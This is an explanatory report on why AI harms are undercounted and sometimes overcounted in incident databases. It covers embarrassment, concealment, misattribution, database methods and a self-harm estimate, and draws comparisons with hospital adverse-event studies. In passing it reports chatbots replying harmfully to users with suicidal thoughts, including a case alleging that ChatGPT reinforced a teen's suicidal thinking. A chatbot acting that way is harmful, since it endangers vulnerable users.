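# How embarrassment, concealment and misattribution bias the evidence on harms caused by AI

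## How does an AI failure become evidence, and where can it be lost?

Most of what researchers and regulators know about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from records that somebody chose to make. A journalist covers a case and a volunteer adds it to an incident database, a customer complains to a software company, a worker answers a survey, or a company notifies a regulator. If nobody reports a failure, it usually goes unrecorded. Underreporting is the gap between the failures that occurred and those on record, whatever the reason. Other fields have the same problem. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) lists drug side effects, traffic accidents and human rights violations among the events with distorted counts.

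People have particular reasons to stay silent about AI failures. Someone who trusted a chatbot's wrong answer may feel foolish, or fear losing a job or being sued. Others never notice the error, or notice it but blame something else. An invented but ordinary case shows how such a failure goes unrecorded.

An employee at a consulting firm asks an AI chatbot to help draft a market report. The draft contains a growth rate that the chatbot made up, and the employee sends the client the report without checking it. Two days later the employee looks for the source, finds that none exists, and sends a corrected version with a note that it replaces the earlier file. The client has not yet used the number. The employee tells nobody what happened.

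Several kinds of record could have captured this failure. The employer may keep a log of errors, but only the employee could have written the entry. The company that runs the chatbot accepts support tickets, but the employee had already fixed the problem and had little reason to submit one. A survey might have picked it up if a researcher had happened to ask and the employee had answered frankly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, invites people to submit even doubtful cases, but it is built mostly from news articles, and a journalist is unlikely to write about a number that somebody replaced after two days.

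A wrong growth rate in a consulting report falls far short of what the EU's AI Act requires companies to report to regulators. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report only serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of these, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The high-risk rules are also not yet fully in force. According to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), the EU has moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law.

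Cases like this are probably common. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI, and 57% said they hid their use of it. These figures do not show how many of the mistakes stayed hidden, since a person can hide AI use without having made a mistake with it.

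The consultant's error is an AI-assisted failure, meaning an error or harm to which the output or action of an AI system contributed, whether or not a person also erred. It is also a near miss, a failure that somebody caught or that by luck did no harm. If the client had lost money by acting on the number, the case would have been an AI incident, an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual harm. Institutions define "incident" differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental organisation OECD, reserves the word for actual harm, including financial loss, and classes near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database accepts both alleged harm and near harm, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents. Because of these definitions,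 two counts of incidents can differ even if nobody has concealed anything.

### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could detect it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
- Recording: a record of it comes into being and survives.
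- Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definitions.

The same sequence applies to an employer's log or a regulator's file, though the chance of passing each step differs. The consultant's error passed the detection and attribution steps because the employee found it and knew where it came from. It was not disclosed, although traces of it survived in the chat history and in two versions of the report.

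If the employee had never looked for the source, the error would have been lost at the detection stage. This is non-recognition, which means not noticing that something went wrong or not regarding it as harm. Nobody decides to stay silent in such cases, so a promise of anonymity or a friendlier manager would not help reveal the failure.

Misattribution, or naming the wrong cause, happens at the attribution filter. If the client had spotted the number and blamed a careless analyst, the failure might well have been recorded, but as human error. People also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for something it did not do. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. A provider that never connects the incident to its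 system will not realize there is anything to report.

Embarrassment and fear of liability act mainly at disclosure. Concealment means knowingly withholding a failure, or AI's part in it, from someone who would record it. In epidemiology, *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19, and identifying bias* (2021) lists an "unacceptable disease bias", in which patients under-report stigmatised conditions, and notes that it can make studies difficult to compare. In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026), fear of negative judgement significantly lowered students' willingness to disclose, and perceived stigma and unclear rules both increased that fear. Admitting an error made with AI is presumably harder than disclosing AI use, which is what the study examined.

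Many failures are lost at the disclosure stage without anyone concealing them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that users may not send a report because reporting is too burdensome or because they do not know they can. The consultant may have been busy rather than ashamed, and an outside observer could not tell which.

### Who conceals

The person who used the AI system and erred has the most obvious motive to stay silent, since disclosure exposes their own lapse. Bystanders can also find it risky to speak up. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of the employees had seen AI produce output at work that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting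 harmful AI behaviour internally. Yet 90% of executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns. A vendor's survey deserves some caution, but executives who judge by the complaints that reach them could easily believe this.

The person harmed may also keep quiet, out of shame or because an earlier attempt to report harm went badly. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, a few participants said they had tried to report harmful experiences to platforms and were deflected, blamed or ignored. One recalled a lead developer telling complainants that they must have said something the AI picked up on. Some victims' experiences are reported only by others. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform,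 and none directly from a child.

Organisations can hold back more than any individual, because they collect the failures that users and staff report to them. Penalties give them a reason to do so. Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary system for learning from incidents would fail if the prospect of fines deterred companies from reporting. Concealment is hard to prove, however. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US securities regulator. Where a filing leaves out the relevant risk, the researchers cannot tell whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company concealed the cost.

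### The arithmetic of loss

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases along this path "compound multiplicatively". Taken literally, that gives a simple model:

recorded count = true number × detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Each term after the true number is a pass rate, the share of failures reaching a filter that get through it. The product of the six pass rates is the reporting probability, the chance that a failure ends up in a given record. The rates below are made up for illustration; nobody has measured the real ones for AI failures as a whole.

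| Filter | Pass rate | Failures left | Failures left if disclosure is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection | 0.8 | 800 | 800 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 720 | 720 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 576 | 576 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 288 | 58 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 144 | 29 |
| Scope | 1 | 144 | 29 |

Every rate in the main example is at least one half, yet only 144 of 1,000 failures reach the record. If embarrassment or legal advice lowers disclosure from 0.5 to 0.1, about 29 remain. Encouraging candour has limited effect because 424 of the 856 missing failures disappear before anyone can disclose them. Full disclosure would raise the count to 288. Finding the rest would take better checking of AI output, tracing of causes and record-keeping, and a database that picks up more of what people report.

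If disclosure doubles from 0.1 one year to 0.2 the next, perhaps because employers stop punishing mistakes, records double from about 29 to about 58 even though the number of failures stays at 1,000. A reader of the database would see what looks like a steep rise in harm. If failures double while disclosure halves, the number of records stays the same.

The count alone cannot show which of these has occurred. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* treats this as a problem of identifiability, because an analyst cannot separate the true count from the reporting probability using only the observed count. The 144 records would fit 1,000 failures at a reporting probability of 14.4% and 14,400 failures at 1% equally well. Separating the two requires outside information, such as a second independent list of cases.

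The true number of harms can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous or because people use them more. Mengesha and colleagues therefore separate the frequency of harm per use from exposure, the amount of AI use in which a given harm could have occurred. Reporting may well change with exposure too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI risks, notes that public attention to AI brings in more incident reports while use is growing, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that the growing underreporting probably far outweighs the effect of attention, but offers this as a judgement and does not measure it.

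Survey answers pass through fewer filters than news-based records, but they still depend on disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that in a poll of 2,037 working US adults for the software company WalkMe, 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. The drop could mean that workers have become more open with their colleagues, or that they have become less willing to admit the habit to a pollster.

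### Why uneven loss does more damage

If every kind of failure had the same reporting probability, the total would be far too low, but most comparisons would still hold. A harm twice as common as another would still produce about twice as many records, and a single correction factor would fix all the counts. Stable biases also cancel out between periods, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute counts. Even a uniform loss can hide rare failures, though. With a reporting probability of 2.9%, a type of failure that occurred 20 times is more likely than not to leave no record, and a careless reader may mistake the lack of records for safety.

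Differential underreporting is underreporting that differs between kinds of harm, groups or periods. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of the problems that residents report to city governments, describes it as people facing similar problems but reporting them differently, and adds that researchers rarely observe an incident unless somebody reports it. For example, if 1,000 embarrassing private errors have a disclosure rate of 0.1, 400 public chatbot blunders have a disclosure rate of 0.5, and the other rates are those in the table, the private errors leave about 29 records and the blunders about 58. The blunders then look twice as common in the database, although there were two and a half times as many private errors, and multiplying both counts by the same correction factor would not change that ranking.

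Statisticians simulated the same effect in work on child maltreatment. In *A Test for Differential Ascertainment in Case-Control Studies* (2019), they generated cases in two groups with a true ratio of 0.5, then gave the groups different chances of being recorded. The observed ratio could be "extremely biased", and the bias grew with the difference between those chances. The bias shrank as they added more lists of cases, because a case missing from one list could still appear on another.

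Comparisons between groups of people rest on the same assumption. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) shows what reports can reveal about who suffers harm. Let γ₁ be the rate at which people who suffered harm file reports and γ₀ the rate at which people who did not suffer harm file reports, each divided by the average reporting rate. If γ₁ and γ₀ are the same in every group, and one group files β times as many reports per person as the average, then the share of that group suffering harm exceeds the share in some other group by at least (β − 1)/(γ₁ − γ₀). With β at 1.5, γ₁ at 3 and γ₀ at 0.5, the gap is at least 20 percentage points. But if one group is more ashamed, more afraid or less aware of the reporting channel, this minimum gap is no longer guaranteed, and analysts cannot estimate the group's reporting rates directly from the reports.

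AI failures are likely to be recorded at uneven rates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that incident collections favour acute, legally visible and alarming events, and that dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anybody could report. Mengesha and colleagues give a chatbot's shocking output that goes viral in the United States as an example of a failure with a high chance of inclusion. Their example of a failure with a low chance is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

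## How much do AI incident databases miss?

Nobody knows what share of AI failures the public incident databases capture, and for most kinds of harm the figures needed to work it out do not exist. The few available comparisons suggest that the share is small and varies greatly between kinds of harm. The databases also count some events several times and include stories in which no AI system failed, so a large total does not prove that coverage is good.

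### Where the entries come from

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit reports of AI failures, usually news articles, through a public web form. Editors check each report against the database's definition of an incident, then either open a new incident or attach the report to an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents. Most contributors submit cases they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or search for coverage in other languages.

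Few people submit reports. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and the other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 AIID incidents and found that most submitters had sent in only one report, while the most prolific were current or former editors. One prolific submitter told them about stopping the search for more articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

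The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository works in a similar way. Anyone can submit a case, and a reviewer checks it before publication. Its scope is wider and includes disputes, such as one over a software company training an image generator on a competitor's pictures. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public", so its definition excludes failures that stay private.

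No one submits incidents to the OECD's monitor, and the process is almost entirely automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a language model determines whether the new one belongs with any of them.

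| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mostly news articles sent in by contributors | Mostly news articles, open to public submissions | Automated news feed |
| Who decides what goes in | Editors | Reviewers | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm and near harm | Incidents and controversies | Actual harm (incidents) and possible harm (hazards) |
| Size | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 | 1,478 entries in a 2026 study | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026 |

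The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which compared how organisations responded to incidents in all three collections. The totals keep growing. By mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The AIID's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

All three collections depend heavily on the news media. The OECD acknowledges that its entries probably cover only some of the incidents and hazards worldwide, and it plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by regulators. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME magazine that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of those to the database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

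### What journalists and editors pick up

News coverage favours the surprising and the controversial. Richards and colleagues expect the AIID to leave out harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described, and note that its reports are almost all in English. Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's incidents in May 2024 concerned the United States alone, compared with 2.3% for India, which has a far larger population. This gap may partly reflect where companies first deployed AI systems, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

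One editor's choice of where to look can change what the AIID records. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press closely and then go back through older coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, and six of those are about events in 2025. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Similar searches in other small countries would probably turn up more cases. Even in the United States, cases can take years to be added. The entries from those same months include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

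Errors in published documents are more likely to be included because strangers can check them. Nineteen entries in the batch concern legal filings, policy papers, journalism and other formal records, and many involve invented citations or quotations. One concerns a KPMG report that allegedly cited nonexistent sources. The consultant's made-up growth rate was a similar mistake, but it was in a private document.

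Rankings of companies by number of incidents are also distorted. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of firms that file with the US securities regulator, except Google's parent Alphabet. But it warns that reliance on the media makes large, English-speaking companies look worse than others. Booth reports that the developer of the AI system is unknown for more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023. Atherton gives the example of scams on Facebook, where news stories name Meta, which owns the platform, but not the tool that the scammers used.

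Companies contribute little information to the AIID themselves. Since 2023 its editors have tried to collect public responses from the organisations that developed or deployed the systems involved. Richards and colleagues checked 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses and found that only five were official, proactive statements by such an organisation. Most entries therefore rely on what outsiders could learn, which is often too little to show why the system failed.

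### Do users really suffer harm so rarely?

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC by who suffered harm. In most of them, the victims had not used the AI system. They included people whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies that lost money to fraudsters impersonating an executive. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents. Hallucination, in which a system presents a false statement as fact, contributed to 56. The researchers conclude that people who choose to use generative AI take on relatively little risk, while others bear most of the harm.

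AI may in fact mostly harm people other than its users, since generative AI has made impersonation easy and an impersonator's victim is nearly always someone else. But incident databases would show the same pattern if harmed users mostly kept quiet. A student who finds a fake nude of herself circulating at school has a clear grievance against another person, and the school or the police may get involved. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad financial advice has to admit having trusted it, and a journalist may not find the story interesting.

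Li and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that people may deliberately conceal unsanctioned AI use at work or in education, so that reports of it are rare even if the practice is common. They also expect some slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or declining critical thinking, to fall largely on users. Such harms seldom appear in either database because both define an incident as a single event. One of the study's coding rules may bias the result further. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, the coders kept the two most severe and judged severity partly by how many people were affected, so harm to a single user could easily be left out.

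Other studies of incident reports reach different conclusions about who is harmed. Velázquez and colleagues earlier analysed 639 reports and found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. In the AIID as a whole, Richards and colleagues found harm to users in 35% of incidents and harm to the general public in 39%, with some incidents counted in both groups. Their users include Tesla drivers and people whom TikTok showed false information about a war, so the 35% is a poor guide to how often chatbots harm the people who talk to them.

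When a harmed user does appear in the databases, the account often comes from somebody else. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. All 1,331 accounts in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* also came from somebody other than the child. The most common specific harm to individual children in that collection was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. The researchers caution that this ranking reflects what becomes public. Other people are much more likely to see a fake nude that spreads through a school than a child talking to a chatbot all night.

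Evidence from outside the databases suggests that silence explains much of the pattern. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne Business School survey reported making mistakes because of AI. Li and colleagues found only 23 cases of improper use among their 499 incidents, meaning cases in which someone used AI for work that needed professional training or had to meet industry standards and did not properly check the result. The two figures measure different things, and most mistakes at work are too small to interest a journalist. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that users seldom make mistakes because of AI.

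The databases also miss harm to non-users. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A database that opens one entry per event cannot convey harm on that scale. Nobody knows whether users or non-users are undercounted more, so we cannot conclude that users suffer more than other people.

### Comparing the databases with outside figures

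Self-driving cars allow a rare check on incident databases, because US regulators require manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes whether or not the press covers them. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in these reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The 2025 figure equals 70% of the total number of entries the AIID held in mid-2026. Between May and July 2026, however, the AIID's editors added only 18 entries on robots, autonomous vehicles and other physical systems. The same crash can appear more than once in the official reports, and most of them concern property damage, so the cases missing from the AIID are mainly minor. Their absence matters less for counting deaths than for estimating how often the cars crash.

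Harmful conversations leave far less of a public trace than crashes. Mengesha and colleagues looked only at conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

The researchers first searched the databases. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. It had 12 for 2025. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories, which are articles about a general pattern rather than one event. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

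They then estimated the number of conversations from other sources:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers took 18% of them to be in the United States and scaled the result up to all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
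2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every week, that rate gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. These figures are the exposure.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. From these the researchers put the share of undesired replies at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

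The estimate of 4 million is a count of conversations, while the databases list incidents, so dividing 4 million by the handful of cases in the databases would not give a meaningful underreporting factor. An incident may involve a person who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot before dying, whereas a conversation in the estimate may contain a single poor reply that did no lasting damage. Calculating an underreporting factor would require the number of people who came to harm partly because of a chatbot's replies, which the study does not estimate.

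The 4 million is itself uncertain. It rests on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% rate, published late in 2025, holds for every week of both years and for users in the United States.
- People raise the subject equally often with other chatbots and get undesired replies equally often. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers, offers chatbots designed to agree with users, so it may well differ from ChatGPT.
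- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week. Some have several, and a long conversation can count in more than one week.
- Test results on "challenging" conversations apply to all relevant conversations. Typical conversations may go better than the tests suggest, although models also tend to do worse as conversations grow longer.
- Web traffic is a fair guide to the number of users, and user numbers rose in a straight line between the known dates.

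The researchers report medium confidence and say each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which puts the 2025 figure between 2 million and 8 million. Even if the error were much larger, bad replies to people in distress would still have been common, and the databases would still have recorded almost none of them, except where someone had died or been physically harmed. Mengesha and colleagues consider this harm too diffuse and private for incident reports, and recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

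The estimate also shows change over time, which a few database entries cannot. Undesired replies rose by a factor of about 1.7 between the two years while relevant conversations tripled, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. The annual totals hide a sharp fall during 2025, which brought the weekly number of undesired conversations back to roughly where it had started, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. The study's inputs imply about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). This calculation relies on every assumption listed above, and especially on the newer models performing as well with real users as they did in OpenAI's tests.

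Many other harms cannot be estimated even roughly. The same researchers looked for AI-assisted cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial firms. The AIID had one matching entry for one year and two for the next. No outside source separated breaches involving AI from other breaches, and the researchers declined to classify the trend.

### Why the counts can also be too high

The self-harm search also showed that databases can overcount. Only three of the OECD monitor's 77 matching entries for 2025 turned out to be distinct individual cases. The monitor was about ten times the size of the AIID, yet it yielded fewer individual cases in both years. The researchers searched the two collections somewhat differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but a larger database does not necessarily contain more failures.

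Many of the duplicates arise because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. A death linked to a chatbot can make the news when it happens, again when the family sues, and again when the company settles, and each round of coverage may create a new entry. In September 2026 the OECD monitor recorded Iowa's plans for spending settlement money from Meta as a separate incident, because the lawsuit concerned harm to teenagers.

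Hazards inflate the combined total further, because the category covers predictions as well as near misses. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, eight were hazards, and none of these described an AI system that had malfunctioned or nearly hurt anyone. They included a speech by China's minister of state security, an appeal by the United Nations' human rights chief and a scientific paper warning of dependence on chatbots. Two entries dated 12 September appear to cover the same news, calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Anyone using the monitor to count near misses would have to remove such items by hand.

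The AIID's human editors avoid many of these problems but have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as a separate incident for every family, and the AIID has a single entry for it. Another entry covers more than 8,000 users whom the messaging service Discord reportedly banned by mistake. Merging cases makes the number of incidents smaller than the number of people harmed. But when researchers try to count the harm within entries that describe a whole pattern, those entries can inflate the total. For the self-harm question, the software that Mengesha and colleagues used put the AIID's 2025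 total at between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all of them from two composite stories.

Media attention affects all the collections. According to Booth, AIID incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer press scrutiny of AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share while others shrink. A harm's share may shrink because journalists have turned to a newer one, even if the harm is no rarer.

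Mengesha and colleagues argue that because underreporting is so widespread, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is a fair judgement about the overall scale of harm, but a minimum count of distinct cases is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Taking the OECD monitor's matching entries for self-harm in 2025 at face value would have given a minimum of 77 cases, but the entries supported only three.

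## What does medicine know about errors that go unreported?

Few outside figures exist to compare with the AI databases, but hospitals have a much better check in their patients' medical records. Staff record test results, drugs, operations and falls in order to treat the patient, whether or not anyone reports a mistake. Reviewers can read these records, decide whether the care did harm, and then ask the hospital whether its safety systems had logged that harm. The share of harmful events missing from those systems is a fairly direct measure of underreporting.

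The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), an internal watchdog, has done this twice with national samples of Medicare patients. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so the results may not hold for younger patients.

### Comparing medical records with hospitals' own counts

The second study, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), covered 770 randomly chosen patients who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses first searched the records of all 834 of the patients' admissions for "triggers", clues such as a fall or a low blood sugar reading, and flagged 220. A second reviewer rechecked the admissions in which the nurses had found nothing and flagged 24 more. Another 149 went forward automatically because the patient had returned to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the full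 records of these 393 admissions and judged whether the patient's care, rather than the illness, had caused harm.

They found 299 harm events, which affected a quarter of the patients. A harm event need not involve an error; it can be, for example, an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The physicians judged only 43% of the events preventable.

In 2023 the HHS inspector general asked the hospitals what they had recorded about these events, and published the answers in 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals replied, covering 266 of the 299 events. Their reporting and surveillance systems had captured 94 of the 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%.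 The share missed was therefore between 49% and 65%, which puts the widely quoted "half" at the low end of the range.

The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found a much higher miss rate. It traced 293 events among patients who left hospital in October 2008. The hospitals had captured 40 of them, for an estimated miss rate of 86%. The inspector general writes, with suitable caution, that the later figure "suggests improvement". Both studies used the same kind of record review on samples of similar size, but they differed in ways that affect the comparison.

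The two studies may differ most in what counted as capturing an event. The 2012 study covered incident reporting systems, which rely largely on staff to file reports, although it also accepted documents such as infection-tracking logs. Administrators described reviews of medical records as a separate method. In the later study, a hospital could count an event picked up by any of its surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare reports that record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may well have become better at finding harm, but the fall from 86% to 49% is much weaker evidence that doctors and nurses have become more willing to report it.

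The reviewers had also changed some of their definitions by 2018. For example, they counted more cases in which staff had failed to give necessary care, and they used newer criteria for sepsis. The hospitals were answering questions about events nearly five years old, compared with two years old in the first study.

### Which events go missing

Hospitals missed some kinds of harm more than others. In the 2012 study, staff had reported every patient fall but only one of 17 events involving catheters. They had reported just two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas a blood clot develops over days. Some administrators worried that the resulting counts pulled money and attention towards preventing falls.

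Severity made little difference in the later study either. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture the more serious events than the temporary ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals missed 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. A ranking based on hospitals' own counts would therefore make teaching hospitals look safer than they are compared with other hospitals.

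Hospitals reported few of the events that they did capture to government agencies. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), compared the 94 captured events with the reporting rules of the states and of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the events and reported five. They reported four of the nine infections that CMS required and one of the eight events that states required; two events fell under both sets of rules. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to states had contributed to a patient's death.

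Hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments if they do not report such infections, yet some still went unreported. Confusion explains some of the gap. Staff at one hospital did not report a bowel infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether staff had misread the rules honestly or because it suited them. The sample is also small. The inspector general counted "don't know" answers as unreported events, so the true number of reports could be higher.

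Patients could in principle report harm themselves, but many would not have known there was anything to report. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, hospitals told patients about only around a third of the harm events.

### The hospitals' explanations

The inspector general also asked why events were missing. TechTarget and Becker's Hospital Review give the same shares:

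| Explanation | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| The event was hard to distinguish from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
| The harm came after discharge | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare puts the share of events that hospitals did not normally record at 18%, which does not change the order. Some hospitals tracked only serious injuries and deaths, or only events on an official list.

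By this account, events were most often missed because staff knew what had happened to the patient but took it for a known complication or a side effect. Another fifth were missed because nobody could separate the effect of the care from the effect of the disease. Together, these two groups make up about two thirds of the missed events.

The 2012 study had similar results. Administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the harm events reportable, for example because no error was visible or because the problem was so common. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but in these cases had not. If staff had reported them, hospitals would have captured 38% of events instead of 14%. The administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

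Some critics think the hospitals were right not to record many of these events. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* gives the example of a stroke patient who could not swallow, received a feeding tube and then developed pneumonia. The inspector general counted this as harm, although a feeding tube was the standard treatment and pneumonia is a known risk of it. The objection has some force, because only 43% of the events in the 2018 sample were preventable. A hospital that recorded all of those and nothing else would still have captured more than the 35% that hospitals actually did.

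But a dispute over definitions cannot explain every unreported event. Those that staff failed to report in the 2012 study included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The inspector general also counts all harm because some complications that cannot be prevented today may become preventable later, and a hospital that does not record them will have no way of noticing.

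### Why managers may not see shame

Shame and fear do not appear among the explanations in the table. This is weak evidence that they played no part, because the answers came from institutions, not from the individuals who had stayed silent. In the 2012 study, administrators had to judge what staff had probably been thinking two years earlier. A manager would be unable to distinguish a nurse who noticed a mistake and hid it from one who never noticed. Managers answering a federal watchdog also have a motive to describe an event as a known complication, to avoid admitting that their staff are afraid to speak.

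The size of this bias is unknown. Staff have to recognise a lapse before they can feel ashamed of it, and many of these events involved no lapse. Shame probably matters most in the smaller group of cases where staff made an avoidable mistake and knew it.

Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), a commentary by the management writer Mark Graban, interprets the hospitals' answers as signs of futility, the belief that reporting changes nothing, more than of fear. The follow-up figures make this plausible: among 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Still, the hospitals' answers are poor evidence for either motive, since finding out what discourages clinicians from reporting requires asking the clinicians themselves.

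### What clinicians say about their silence

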